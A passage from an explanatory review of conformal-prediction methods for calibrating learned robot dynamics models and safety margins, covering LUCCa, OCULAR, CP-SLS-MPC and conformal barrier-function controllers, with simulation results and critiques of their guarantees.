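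The robot plans with MPC, sampling 4,096 random action sequences at each step. The planner adds the calibrated uncertainty to each sequence's cost, plus a penalty of 100,000 whenever the 90% region touches an obstacle. LUCCa therefore both penalizes uncertain states and tightens the obstacle constraint, although the constraint is soft because it is enforced by a large penalty. Looking up ξ adds only 0.3 milliseconds to each planning step.

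The planner looks eight steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. Marques and Berenson found that with a shorter horizon, the robot could gain too much speed to avoid a collision. They also found that a longer horizon could make the regions so large that every path appeared unsafe. The regions grow quickly because LUCCa applies ξ again at every step. If ξ is 3 throughout, eight steps multiply the initial variance by 3⁸, or 6,561, and the standard deviation by 81, before counting any new noise.

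### Tests on a slippery floor

Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa on a simulated point robot that moves in two dimensions and is controlled by acceleration. The model was exact on part of each map. Elsewhere the floor was slippery, so the robot travelled 30% further in each step than its model predicted and gained 30% more speed from each command. They ran the same planner 30 times on each of four maps, with and without calibration, using α = 0.1.

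| Map | Collisions with LUCCa | Collisions without calibration | Average steps to goal with LUCCa | Average steps without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0% | 30% | 386 | 410 |
| L-Turn | 3% | 80% | 363 | 292 |
| Passage | 0% | 83% | 505 | 367 |
| U-Turn | 0% | 40% | 637 | 350 |

The uncalibrated figures for the U-Turn are uncertain. The collision rate is 40% and the success rate is 50%, whereas the two rates add up to 100% in every other case. The three remaining runs may have ended without a collision or a success, or one of the figures may be wrong. Even if the collision rate is only 40%, the difference from LUCCa is large.

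LUCCa needed between 24% and 82% more steps than the uncalibrated planner on three of the maps. It is hard to tell from these averages how much LUCCa slows progress, because the uncalibrated planner reached the goal in only six of its 30 L-Turn runs and five of its Passage runs. In the Corridor, where that planner succeeded most often, LUCCa was 6% faster.

LUCCa's guarantee cannot explain such low collision rates. A failure rate of 10% per step would allow the robot to leave its predicted region about 39 times in a run of 386 steps. Leaving the region is harmless unless an obstacle is in the way, and the regions were larger than necessary. The planner also tended to slow down in uncertain areas, which probably helped. The result is good evidence that calibrated uncertainty makes a useful gate, but the 90% figure is a poor guide to the chance of a collision over a whole run.

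A separate test measured coverage directly by simulating 2,500 outcomes for each of several fixed action sequences, from one starting state on the slippery floor and one on the accurately modelled floor. LUCCa's regions contained at least 90% of the outcomes at every step. Without calibration, coverage on the slippery floor was far too low and fell as the predictions went further ahead.

### Conditions on the guarantee

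For an arbitrary model, the theorem covers only the first step of a plan. That step starts from a measured state, as in the calibration data. The theorem doesn't cover later steps because each starts from the uncertain prediction of the previous one, and these inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

Marques and Berenson extend the guarantee to later steps under much stricter conditions. The learned model must be linear with normally distributed noise, though the true dynamics can be nonlinear. The planner must also correct each deviation from the plan within one step, much as the feedback rule of Knuth and colleagues does, and this requires at least as many independent controls as state variables. The proof uses one value of ξ for all states. The simulated robot had four state variables, two controls and limited acceleration, so the proof does not apply to it and its multi-step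 coverage is an experimental result. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to each step separately, and a guarantee for the whole plan would need the union bound.

A more practical limitation is that the calibration data must come from the environment where the robot will operate. LUCCa's tree uses the robot's position on the map, so a factor learned for an icy corner in one building doesn't apply in another. To calibrate for that corner, the robot first has to drive across it without the protection of a calibrated bound. Even in the same building, the planner's choices can change which errors the robot encounters.

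### Recognising the floor from camera images

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, remove the need for data from the new environment by replacing the robot's position with what its camera sees. Their method, OCULAR, uses a depth image and a second image that labels each pixel with a category, such as ice or obstacle. It then calibrates in four stages:

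1. Project the labelled pixels onto the ground to make a small map of the area ahead of the robot.
2. Compress this map into a few numbers, six in the experiments, with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input from a compressed version.
3. Fit a decision tree that groups moves by velocity, action and these numbers.
4. Use separate calibration data to compute a factor ξ for each group, as in LUCCa.

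A robot that has driven on ice in several places can widen its prediction regions when it sees ice somewhere new. The guarantee requires moves in the new environment to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so ice must be equally slippery everywhere and the robot must have driven on it before. A new map may also contain more ice than the old ones. Calibrating each group of moves separately reduces this problem, because a change in how often the robot meets ice does not matter if the errors within each group stay the same.

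The researchers used the same kind of point robot as before, on four new maps. LUCCa was calibrated with data from the map under test, while OCULAR used only data from the other three. The table gives the results for one map, labelled S. Region size is the median region volume relative to the volume of the smallest region of the same shape that would contain 90% of outcomes.

| Method | Coverage where the model is accurate | Coverage on slippery floor | Region size where the model is accurate | Region size on slippery floor |
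|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| One factor for the whole map | 100% | 69.7% | 50.26 | 0.84 |
| LUCCa | 91.4% | 93.4% | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| OCULAR without images | 100% | 89.3% | 57.86 | 0.97 |
| OCULAR | 90.6% | 93.4% | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The single factor has the same weakness as the single bound in the wet-floor example, but more severely. Its regions are 50 times too large where the model is accurate and still too small where the floor is slippery. OCULAR comes as close to the ideal size as LUCCa does, without any data from the map.

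In the planning tests, LUCCa and OCULAR reached the goal without a collision in all 30 runs on each map. The uncalibrated planner succeeded in 33% of runs on one map, 7% on another and none on the other two. The single factor was too cautious and failed in every run on every map. Its regions were so large that every sampled plan touched an obstacle, so the collision penalty no longer separated good plans from bad ones and the robot drove towards the goal. This is a danger of treating safety as a penalty. With a hard constraint and a backup controller, the robot would probably have stopped.

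The images contributed less to these planning results than one would expect from the coverage figures. OCULAR without images also completed every run without a collision and took only 2% to 7% more steps than the full version. It could still distinguish fast moves from slow ones, which was apparently enough to keep the robot from building up too much speed.

OCULAR also worked with more realistic sensor data. The project page for *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) gives planning results for three snow-covered road junctions in Isaac Sim, a simulator that can produce camera images. LUCCa and OCULAR again completed all 30 runs on each map, while the uncalibrated planner and the one with a single factor completed none. OCULAR needed about 41% fewer steps than LUCCa on two maps and almost the same number on the third.

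In all these tests, the robot had perfect depth measurements and perfectly labelled images. On a real road, thin ice can look like wet asphalt. If the camera cannot tell them apart, OCULAR puts both in the same group, and coverage on the ice may again be far below the group's average. Marques and Berenson also report that some settings of the autoencoder and decision tree produce poor groups and too little coverage. They trained the autoencoder only to reproduce the map, so its six numbers may leave out details that affect the robot's motion. As with LUCCa, the guarantee for an arbitrary environment covers one step, and predictions further ahead rely on a heuristic.

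### Calibrating over whole planning problems

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, obtain a guarantee for the whole journey by making each planning problem a single item of calibration data. A problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of obstacles and a time limit. The method assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, and it works as follows:

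1. For each calibration problem, use the approximate model to find plans that reach the goal without a collision.
2. Execute the plans on the real robot and record the greatest distance between the planned and actual states at any step of any plan. This is the problem's score.
3. Sort the scores and choose q̂ in the usual way.
4. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q̂, shrink the goal by q̂ on all sides, and solve the resulting problem with any planner.

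If the robot stays within q̂ of its plan, it cannot hit a real obstacle and must finish inside the real goal. Since one score covers every step, no union bound is needed.

The score should be the worst deviation over all plans that solve the problem according to the model. The bound then holds whichever plan the planner chooses, even one that exploits a weakness of the model. But there are usually too many such plans to try. Natraj and colleagues used ten plans per problem in their experiments, so the guarantee does not fully apply to the practical version, because a new plan could deviate further than any of the ten.

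The experiments simulated two robots in a square area 25 units wide with five round obstacles. One was a car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted. The other was a quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as its model. Each version of each robot had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems. For both robots, the planner's plans succeeded at least as often as required. When the required probability of success was 90%, the quadrotor completed all the tasks for which it had a plan, while a planner without the margin completed about 55% of the same tasks.

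The safety margin q̂ can prevent the planner from finding a plan. The robots in this method follow a fixed sequence of commands, so their errors accumulate. A car that moves 20% too slowly will be 3 units behind after a planned straight drive of 15 units. If q̂ is 3, a goal with a radius of 5 shrinks to a radius of 2, and if q̂ is 5 or more, at most a single point remains. The margin is also the same at every step, although the robot is exactly on its plan at the start. The robot therefore cannot start closer than q̂ to an obstacle, even if its first movement would be safe. In the experiments, the planner found plans for a smaller share of problems as the required probability rose, but Natraj and colleagues describe the decline as moderate for the car and the success rate as still high for the quadrotor.

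Leaving out the unsolved problems can also weaken the guarantee for the plans the robot executes. With α = 0.1, the robot can deviate by more than q̂ in at most 10% of all problems. If the planner solves only 80% of them, and all of these deviations occur in the solved problems, the robot could deviate by more than q̂ in as many as 12.5% of the plans it executes. Completion rates in the experiments stayed above the required levels, so this caused no visible problem.

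Natraj and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to each individual task. A delivery robot that mostly makes short trips along empty corridors could meet a 90% requirement and still fail most of its trips through a crowded loading bay. Engineers could calibrate difficult jobs separately, but they would need data from enough of those jobs.

Calibration would also be difficult on a physical robot. Ten plans for each of 100 problems require 1,000 runs, all planned without a safety margin. If those runs failed as often as the quadrotor's unprotected plans did in the tests, about 450 would end in a collision or miss the goal. Researchers could avoid the collisions by executing the plans in an empty hall with imaginary obstacles, but the errors would then be representative only if the robot moves the same way near real walls, which is doubtful for a drone.

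## Calibrated bounds outside the training data, 2023 onward

A conformal bound applies only to the conditions in which the robot recorded its calibration errors. In the earlier wet-floor example, a 90% bound calibrated on dry floor is 1.6 cm. On wet floor, where errors are five times larger, that bound covers only 26% of moves, and more measurements from the dry floor would not help.

A robot can respond by correcting the bound after each miss, switching to a more cautious controller when something looks unfamiliar, or giving more weight to the past errors most relevant to its next move. Statisticians developed the first and third methods in 2021 and 2022, and roboticists soon built them into planners.

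### Correcting the bound after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the failure rate used to compute the bound:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target failure rate, αₜ is the rate used at step t, and γ is a step size. The term errₜ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next region, while a success raises αₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one move in ten is a miss.

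The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. Over T steps, the fraction of misses can exceed α by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), a bound that shrinks towards zero as T grows. The table gives the consequences for two step sizes when αₜ starts at 0.1.

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive misses before the region becomes the whole state space | 23 | 3 |
| Upper limit on misses in the first 100 steps | 31 | 13 |
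| Upper limit on misses in the first 10,000 steps | 1,021 | 1,003 |

With the smaller step size, a robot that takes ten steps a second could miss at every step for 2.3 seconds before its region becomes infinite. The larger step size reacts sooner, but a single miss cuts αₜ from 10% to 5.5%. Gibbs and Candès warn that large swings can make the method alternate between overcautious and overconfident regions.

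The rule limits the number of misses but not their timing. A robot that spends a tenth of its time on ice could have all its misses there. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to planners based on adaptive conformal prediction, which lack a guarantee for each point in time.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over windows of 500 trading days stayed close to 90% for all of them, whereas a fixed bound failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For the robot above, 500 steps would take 50 seconds, and it could hit something in far less time.

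Later versions adapt better but have a similar limitation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors used to build the region, but its coverage theorem is still a long-run average. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), suitably shrinking step sizes preserve that average and let the bound settle on the correct value when the data come from one fixed distribution. Smaller steps would also make a robot slower to react to a late change.

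In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) put the update rule inside an MPC planner and tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. They assume the drone's own dynamics are known and use the method for the frisbee's predicted path. They can run several step sizes in parallel, weighted by recent performance, to avoid relying on one.

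A robot that predicts six steps ahead must wait six steps to check that prediction, so the region for it depends on forecasts made before the robot saw the latest change. The theorem of Dixit and colleagues covers only the average for one-step predictions.

### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

A planner can also stop relying on its model altogether when it detects something unlike the training data. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies this to a self-driving car near a pedestrian. As in the frisbee study, the learned model predicts the motion of something other than the robot, here the pedestrian, and the robot's own dynamics are assumed known.

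Ten small neural networks predict where the pedestrian will go, and the detector measures how far their predictions spread in the widest direction. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from the spreads recorded for ordinary pedestrians. Each recorded walk supplies only one calibration point, because points from the same walk would be statistically dependent.

Below the threshold, the car avoids the average predicted path. Above it, the car does not use the networks' predictions and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. This second controller is safe only if the pedestrian never exceeds that speed and the car still has a path that avoids all those positions.

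The conformal guarantee limits the rate of false alarms. If the threshold allows a 4% failure rate, an ordinary pedestrian should trigger the alarm in at most 4% of checks. The guarantee does not limit missed detections, because that would require knowing how far the networks' predictions spread for every kind of unusual behaviour.

The researchers ran 20 simulations with each of five planners. In the ordinary case, the pedestrian followed a recorded walk. In the other case, which the paper calls "insurance fraud", the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car at full speed.

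| Planner | Got past an ordinary pedestrian | Avoided the pedestrian running at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Networks only | 70% | No |
| Conformal margin around the prediction (SPDE) | 60% | No |
| Detector with fallback | 60% | Yes |
| Calibrated reachable sets (MARC) | Consistently too cautious | Yes |
| Maximum-speed reachable sets only | Consistently too cautious | Yes |

The SPDE planner failed because its margin was based on data from people who do not run at cars. The detector matched SPDE's progress when people behaved ordinarily and avoided every collision when they ran at the car. However, even if all 20 of its simulations had been attacks, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

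In separate tests, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and recognised unusual behaviour 91.3% of the time. Contreras and colleagues also tested it on recorded traffic with Trajectron++, a larger prediction model, flagging a whole trajectory if any step exceeded the threshold. This caught 211 of 230 altered trajectories but also flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary ones, or 13.9%. That is higher than the 4% rate set for individual points because a trajectory contains many points, any of which can exceed the threshold.

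An engineer applying this approach to a robot's own motion would have to replace the maximum walking speed with a maximum model error. People's top speed is fairly well known, but a learned model's worst error on an unfamiliar surface usually is not. Like Kahn's planner, the detector would miss errors that all its networks share.

### Giving relevant errors more weight

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old calibration data but counts some errors more than others. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proved a limit on how much coverage this method can lose when the data are not exchangeable. Each past error gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new move gets a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives shares w̃ᵢ that add up to 1. The bound q̂ is the smallest number for which the shares of past errors no larger than q̂ add up to at least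 1 − α.

The new move's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. If its share of the total weight is larger than α, no finite bound exists. The weights of the past errors must therefore add up to at least 1/α − 1, which is also the minimum number of past errors in the unweighted method.

The coverage guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if past error i and the new error swapped places. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

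Suppose a robot records 40 errors on a dry floor and then 20 on a wet floor, where it is about to move again. Every wet-floor error is larger than every dry-floor error.

| | Equal weights | Dry-floor errors weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share of the dry-floor errors | 66% | 16% |
| 90% bound | 15th smallest wet-floor error | 19th smallest wet-floor error |
| Guaranteed coverage | 24% | 74% |
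| Actual coverage on wet floor | 71% | 90% |

Weighting restores the coverage in this case, although the guarantee is much weaker than the coverage actually achieved. If the robot had no error measurements from wet floors, weighting could produce a correct finite bound only by luck.

The weights in this example depend only on when the robot recorded each error, so they can be fixed in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for weights of this kind, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also requires them. If a planner chooses weights based on the states in its data, the guarantee needs a further argument.

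### Planning beyond the data with CP-SLS-MPC

The trusted-domain methods of Knuth, Chou and others confine a robot to states and actions close to its training data. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, let it leave temporarily. Their method, CP-SLS-MPC, combines weighted conformal prediction with system level synthesis (SLS), a technique for choosing a path and the controller that follows it at the same time. It computes an error region for each planned state and action:

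1. A neural network f̂ predicts the next state, and a second network predicts the typical size and shape of the error as a covariance matrix Σ.
2. The planner scores every calibration error by its Mahalanobis distance, as LUCCa does, using the Σ predicted for the planned state and action.
3. Each calibration error gets a weight of ρᵈ, where d is the distance from its state and action to the planned ones and ρ is at most 1.
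4. The weighted quantile of the scores sets the size of an ellipsoid with the shape of Σ.

The ellipsoid can change in size and shape along the path. The planner then has to work out how errors at one step affect later ones. SLS writes the robot's state at step k as

actual state = planned state + Σⱼ Φˣ(k, j) ξⱼ

where ξⱼ represents the model error at step j, scaled to a length of at most 1. The matrix Φˣ(k, j) describes how much of this error remains at step k, and a second set of matrices, Φᵘ, describes the controller's corrections. The planner chooses both sets together with the path. Adding up the largest possible effects gives a reachable tube, which must stay clear of obstacles and within the robot's control limits.

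For example, suppose a robot moves along a line with an error of up to 5 cm at each step. A controller that removes 40% of the deviation at each step gives a tube with a half-width of 9.8 cm after three steps. One that removes 80% gives 6.2 cm, but it may have to correct by 4.8 cm in a single step instead of 3.2 cm, which leaves less of the motors' capacity for the task. In Koller's method, the engineer fixed this feedback in advance, whereas CP-SLS-MPC can correct strongly near an obstacle and gently elsewhere.

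The planner looks 15 steps ahead and adds each newly observed model error to its calibration data. An optional term in its objective favours paths near states in the calibration data, so the robot can avoid an unfamiliar area when there is another route.

### Results on simulated cars and a quadcopter

The researchers compared CP-SLS-MPC with two alternatives: MPC without safety margins, and a version whose error region is a ball of fixed size. They ran each method ten times per task.

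| | No margins | Fixed-size ball | CP-SLS-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in familiar conditions, safe runs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Friction car, safe runs | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter, successful runs | 4 | Not reported | 8 |
| Planning time per step, friction car | 54 ms | 131 ms | 130 ms |
| Planning time per step, quadcopter | 63 ms | Not reported | 222 ms |

The friction car had training data from both sides of a four-metre strip but none from the strip itself. When it crossed the strip, unmodelled effects made it slip forwards and steer towards an obstacle. CP-SLS-MPC kept the car further from the obstacle than the alternatives did and avoided it in all ten runs, compared with eight or nine for the alternatives. This difference in safe runs is weak evidence. If two of 20 runs were bound to fail regardless of the planner, both would fall in the group without margins 24% of the time.

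The quadcopter had more room for improvement. Its obstacle was a sphere surrounded by a shell 0.2 m thick, in which the drone experienced a downward pull absent from the training data. The change was mild, since the pull was at most about 0.16 m/s², less than 2% of gravity. One of the two failures of CP-SLS-MPC was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. The comparison has no results for a fixed margin, so it cannot show whether the drone needed a calibrated margin or whether a fixed one would have been enough.

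CP-SLS-MPC took 2.4 times as long to plan as the planner without margins for the cars and 3.5 times as long for the quadcopter. The quadcopter's model advances in steps of 50 ms. On the laptop used, the planner without margins took slightly longer than one step to plan, and CP-SLS-MPC took more than four times as long as a step. Neither could therefore replan at every step on a real drone, which can't pause in flight while the planner runs, as a simulator can.

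In another test, the car started and drove entirely outside the positions in its training data. It reached its goal reliably, but the bound was wrong at first, when the car had the least experience of its surroundings. The car's errors fell outside the predicted ellipsoids, then returned inside as it collected new data.

In testing, the bound adapted faster when the initial calibration set was smaller. Judging by the published settings, this is probably because distant calibration points keep much of their weight, so a larger set takes more new errors to outweigh. With ρ = 0.97, a point 15 units away still has a weight of 0.63, and 15 units is a typical distance between random points in the car's sampled range if distances are in raw units. At the allowed failure rate of 0.67% per step, the robot would need roughly nine large new errors to raise the bound with 2,250 calibration points, but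 about 40 with the 10,000 points used in the friction test.

A smaller ρ would give nearby data a larger share of the weight, but it could leave too little total weight for a finite region. A failure rate of 0.67% requires a total weight of at least 149. If all 30,000 of the quadcopter's calibration points were 10 units away, the total would be about 3,200 with ρ = 0.8, the setting used. With ρ = 0.5, it would be only 29, and the region would be infinite.

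The optional cost worked well where the robot had another route. When the training data left out a circle in the middle of the map, the cost led the car to take a longer path that mostly avoided the circle. The average prediction error fell by 88%, and planning time barely changed. Srinivasan and colleagues do not report how much longer the path was.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually across state-action space, so that the score distributions at two points a distance d apart differ by at most εd in total variation. Coverage at a planned point then falls by at most 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration data, plus a further loss that grows with the tube's width.

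Computing the guaranteed probability requires ε, which the planner does not estimate. If the weighted average distance is 10 and ε is 0.01, coverage could fall by 20 percentage points at each step, leaving a 15-step plan with no meaningful guarantee. Limiting the total loss over the plan to 10 percentage points would require ε below 0.00033, even before counting the width of the tube. These are worst-case figures, and actual coverage can be much higher. On familiar ground, the car's errors stayed inside their regions more than 99.33% of the time, as intended.

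The assumption also fits the method's setting poorly. Srinivasan and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so the model error at a given state and action is a single number. Two single-valued distributions have a total variation distance of 1 unless their values are equal, however close those values are. An error that varies smoothly, which the Lipschitz methods could bound, would therefore violate the assumption. The assumption makes more sense when the scores are random, as in the artificial example the paper uses to check its formula.

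In the friction test, the extra steering also switched on abruptly at the edge of the unfamiliar strip. The good results suggest that the planner can handle a sudden change, but the theorem does not explain them.

Replanning weakens the guarantee further. The planner allows a failure probability of 0.1/15, or 0.67%, at each step of a plan. Over one 15-step plan the total is 10%. Because the robot makes a new plan after every action, the failure probabilities of the first steps also add up:

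| Steps executed | Guaranteed probability of no violation, with no distribution shift |
|---|---|
| 15 | 90% |
| 75 | 50% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 150 | 0% |

At 20 steps a second, the guarantee is empty after 7.5 seconds, though the robot will not necessarily have crashed by then. If the failures were independent, it would have a 37% chance of staying inside every error region for 150 steps, and leaving a region is often harmless. An hour of driving at the same rate takes 72,000 steps, and a 90% guarantee for all of them would require calibration weights that add up to about 720,000.

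Koller's method avoids this problem but needs a norm bound. Natraj's also avoids it but needs much more driving to collect the calibration data.

CP-SLS-MPC also has no backup controller, and its plans do not have to end in a safe region. The theorem applies only while the planner keeps finding solutions. If it fails to find one when the robot is moving fast towards a wall, the method provides no safe action.

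The practical version departs from the theory in three more ways:

- It replaces the curved dynamics with a linear approximation and leaves out the allowance for the resulting error. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this error is small in practice, but it could matter more in fast manoeuvres.
- Its weights depend on where the calibration points lie, although the original theorem requires weights fixed in advance.
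- Data collected during a run depend on earlier actions and errors, whereas the proof assumes that calibration errors are independent of the next one. The researchers argue that the theorem is still adequate with a large initial calibration set. But a large set is also what makes new data slow to change the bound.

Some of these problems have known remedies. Versions of SLS that include the linearisation error exist, and an engineer could add a backup controller. The unknown ε is harder to address because, like the norm bound B, it concerns places where the robot has no data.

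### Generating errors for a changed environment

Rahaman and colleagues instead have the robot measure a feature of its surroundings that affects prediction errors, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model learns how the errors vary with this feature. When the feature changes, the model generates matching errors, which the planner uses for calibration. As in the work of Dixit and of Contreras, the predictions are about other agents, and the robot's own dynamics are known.

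Generated errors may differ from real ones, so the method adds a correction. One version allows up to a fraction ρ of the real errors to be arbitrarily different, and the rest to be larger by at most ε. (ρ and ε have different meanings in CP-SLS-MPC.) With plenty of data, a 90% bound is roughly the (90% + ρ) quantile of the generated errors, plus ε. If ρ is 3%, ε is 5 cm and the 93% quantile is 22 cm, the bound is 27 cm.

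The correction is valid only if ρ and ε are large enough, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior information. They estimate the size from a few recordings made in the new conditions. If none exist, they pool data from the most similar conditions the robot has encountered, which assumes that the errors do not change abruptly between conditions.

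The score is the largest scaled error across all time steps, prediction lengths and agents, so one bound covers the whole run and replanning adds no risk. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step.

The researchers simulated a car driving in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They used ten environments, in which those agents steered towards different positions across the corridor. The measured feature was the agents' average sideways speed. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five of the environments, so the other five were new to it.

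When the car followed its initial plan without replanning, calibrating on a single environment led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on generated errors without the correction also led to violations. With the correction, safety was nearly perfect and coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments. Replanning reduced collisions even for the versions whose coverage was too low, so a low collision rate alone is poor evidence that a bound is correct.

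The planner took about 42 ms per step when it generated no error samples, and up to half a second when it generated 500 to 1,000. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but half a second is four times the simulated car's 125 ms time step. Generating the samples in advance for a range of conditions might remove most of the delay.

The same idea could apply to a robot's own dynamics if the robot can measure what changes them, such as its payload or tyre grip. Rahaman and colleagues did not test this, and they leave for future work cases where conditions change several times during a run or where other agents change their behaviour in response to the robot.

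## When the safety margin changes the errors it was meant to bound, 2025 onward

A robot can also cause a distribution shift itself. Suppose an engineer measures the errors of a drone's model during steady flight, turns them into a safety margin and builds a controller that keeps this margin. The controller brakes hard near obstacles, which the drone never did during the measurements. If the model predicts hard braking poorly, the new errors will be larger than the measured ones and the margin will be too small. The engineer could measure again, but a new margin would lead to another controller with different errors.

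The method of Natraj and colleagues avoids this circularity only in theory, because calibration would have to include every possible plan. The circularity is clearest in methods that put one measured error bound directly into the rule that selects each command.

### A barrier condition with a measured margin

A control barrier function (CBF), written h, gives each state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The models in this section predict how fast the state changes, instead of the next state, so the model error is also a rate, such as an error in metres per second. The robot stays safe if it always obeys the condition

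rate of change of h ≥ −γh

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so it cannot fall any further. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. A safety filter can enforce the condition by choosing, from the commands that satisfy it, the one closest to the proposed command. For many models, this is an optimisation problem small enough to solve at every control step, without planning a path.

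The robot only knows the rate that its model predicts. If the model error is never larger than r, the filter can allow for the worst case:

predicted rate of change of h ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖ r

Here ‖∇h‖ is the most that h can change per unit change in the state. Suppose h is the distance to a wall, so ‖∇h‖ is 1, and that γ is 0.5 per second and r is 0.2 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Permitted approach speed without a margin | With the margin |
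|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | Must back away at 0.1 m/s |

The margin slows the robot everywhere and keeps it from planning to go closer than r/γ, or 0.4 m.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, obtain r from conformal prediction, an approach they call conformal robustness. They run the robot from random starting states for a fixed time T, score each run by its largest model error, and apply split conformal prediction to the scores. The robot then stays in the safe set for T seconds with the chosen probability. They add the same margin to control Lyapunov functions (CLFs), which guide a system towards a target state.

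They tested the method on four simulated systems with models fitted to data:

| System | Duration of a run | Required probability | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 5 s | 90% | 0.196 |
| Car following another car | 5 s | 95% | 0.102 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | 10 s | 90% | 0.554 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 5 s | 95% | 0.144 |

In all four, the controller with the margin met its safety or stability limit, while the same type of controller without a margin did not. The margin restricted the following car only slightly. That car had to stay at least one second behind a leader driving at 15 m/s, and by the condition above, the margin adds only about 7 cm to the gap at steady speed. The margin restricted the steering car more, since it was over half the car's constant speed of 1 m/s.

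The steering car's barrier function was a neural network, and its training penalized violations of the barrier condition but did not rule them out. Hsu and Tsukamoto show how a second round of conformal prediction can bound the remaining violations, but note that this bound alone does not guarantee safety.

The theorem assumes that the score of a new run is exchangeable with the calibration scores. It allows runs to use different controllers, but changing the controller usually changes the errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention weighted conformal prediction as a way to relax the assumption, with some loss of coverage.

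### How a margin can make a safe robot unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the calibration controller is always safe and the controller built from its errors always fails. The robot moves along a line, starts at a random position between 0 and 1, and must keep its position x at or above zero for 2 seconds. Its velocity ẋ depends on the command u:

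model: ẋ = u

truth: ẋ = −(1 + x) u

The model predicts that a positive command moves the robot away from the edge at zero, but the command actually moves the robot towards it.

During calibration, the command is always −0.3. The robot moves away from the edge at a speed of 0.3(1 + x), so every run is safe, but the model predicts that it will approach the edge. The size of the model error is 0.3(2 + x), which grows with x and is largest at the end of the run. A robot that starts at 0 ends at 0.82 with a score of 0.85, and one that starts at 1 ends at 2.64 with a score of 1.39. The 90% quantile of the scores is 1.34, which becomes the margin.

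With h = x and γ = 0.5, the filter now requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The proposed command of −0.3 fails this test at every starting position, so the filter replaces it with 1.34 − 0.5x.

| Position | Command | Predicted velocity | True velocity | Size of model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | +0.84 | −1.68 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | +1.09 | −1.63 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |

The error is about twice the margin from the first instant, and the robot leaves the safe set within 0.63 seconds wherever it starts.

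The margin causes all of these failures. Without it, the filter would require only u ≥ −0.5x, and the command would never be positive inside the safe set. The robot would never move towards the edge, even though its model is completely wrong.

Measuring the errors again would not help, because at the edge the command equals the margin r and the error is 2r. Increasing the margin therefore increases the error by twice that amount.

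A few test commands would reveal a model with the wrong sign, so this exact failure is unlikely on a real robot. But a weaker form of the same feedback occurs whenever the error grows with the command. If the motor delivered 20% less speed than the model predicted, each extra unit of margin would add only 0.2 units of error at the edge, and repeated measurement would converge to a margin that covers the errors that occur when the robot uses it.

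### Updating the margin in episodes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the method by changing the margin gradually. In each episode, they

1. run the controller with the present margin rⱼ from new random starting states and record the largest error in each run,
2. compute a high quantile qⱼ of these errors,
3. choose the next margin so that it covers qⱼ plus the most that the errors could grow because the controller changes, and
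4. build the next controller with this margin.

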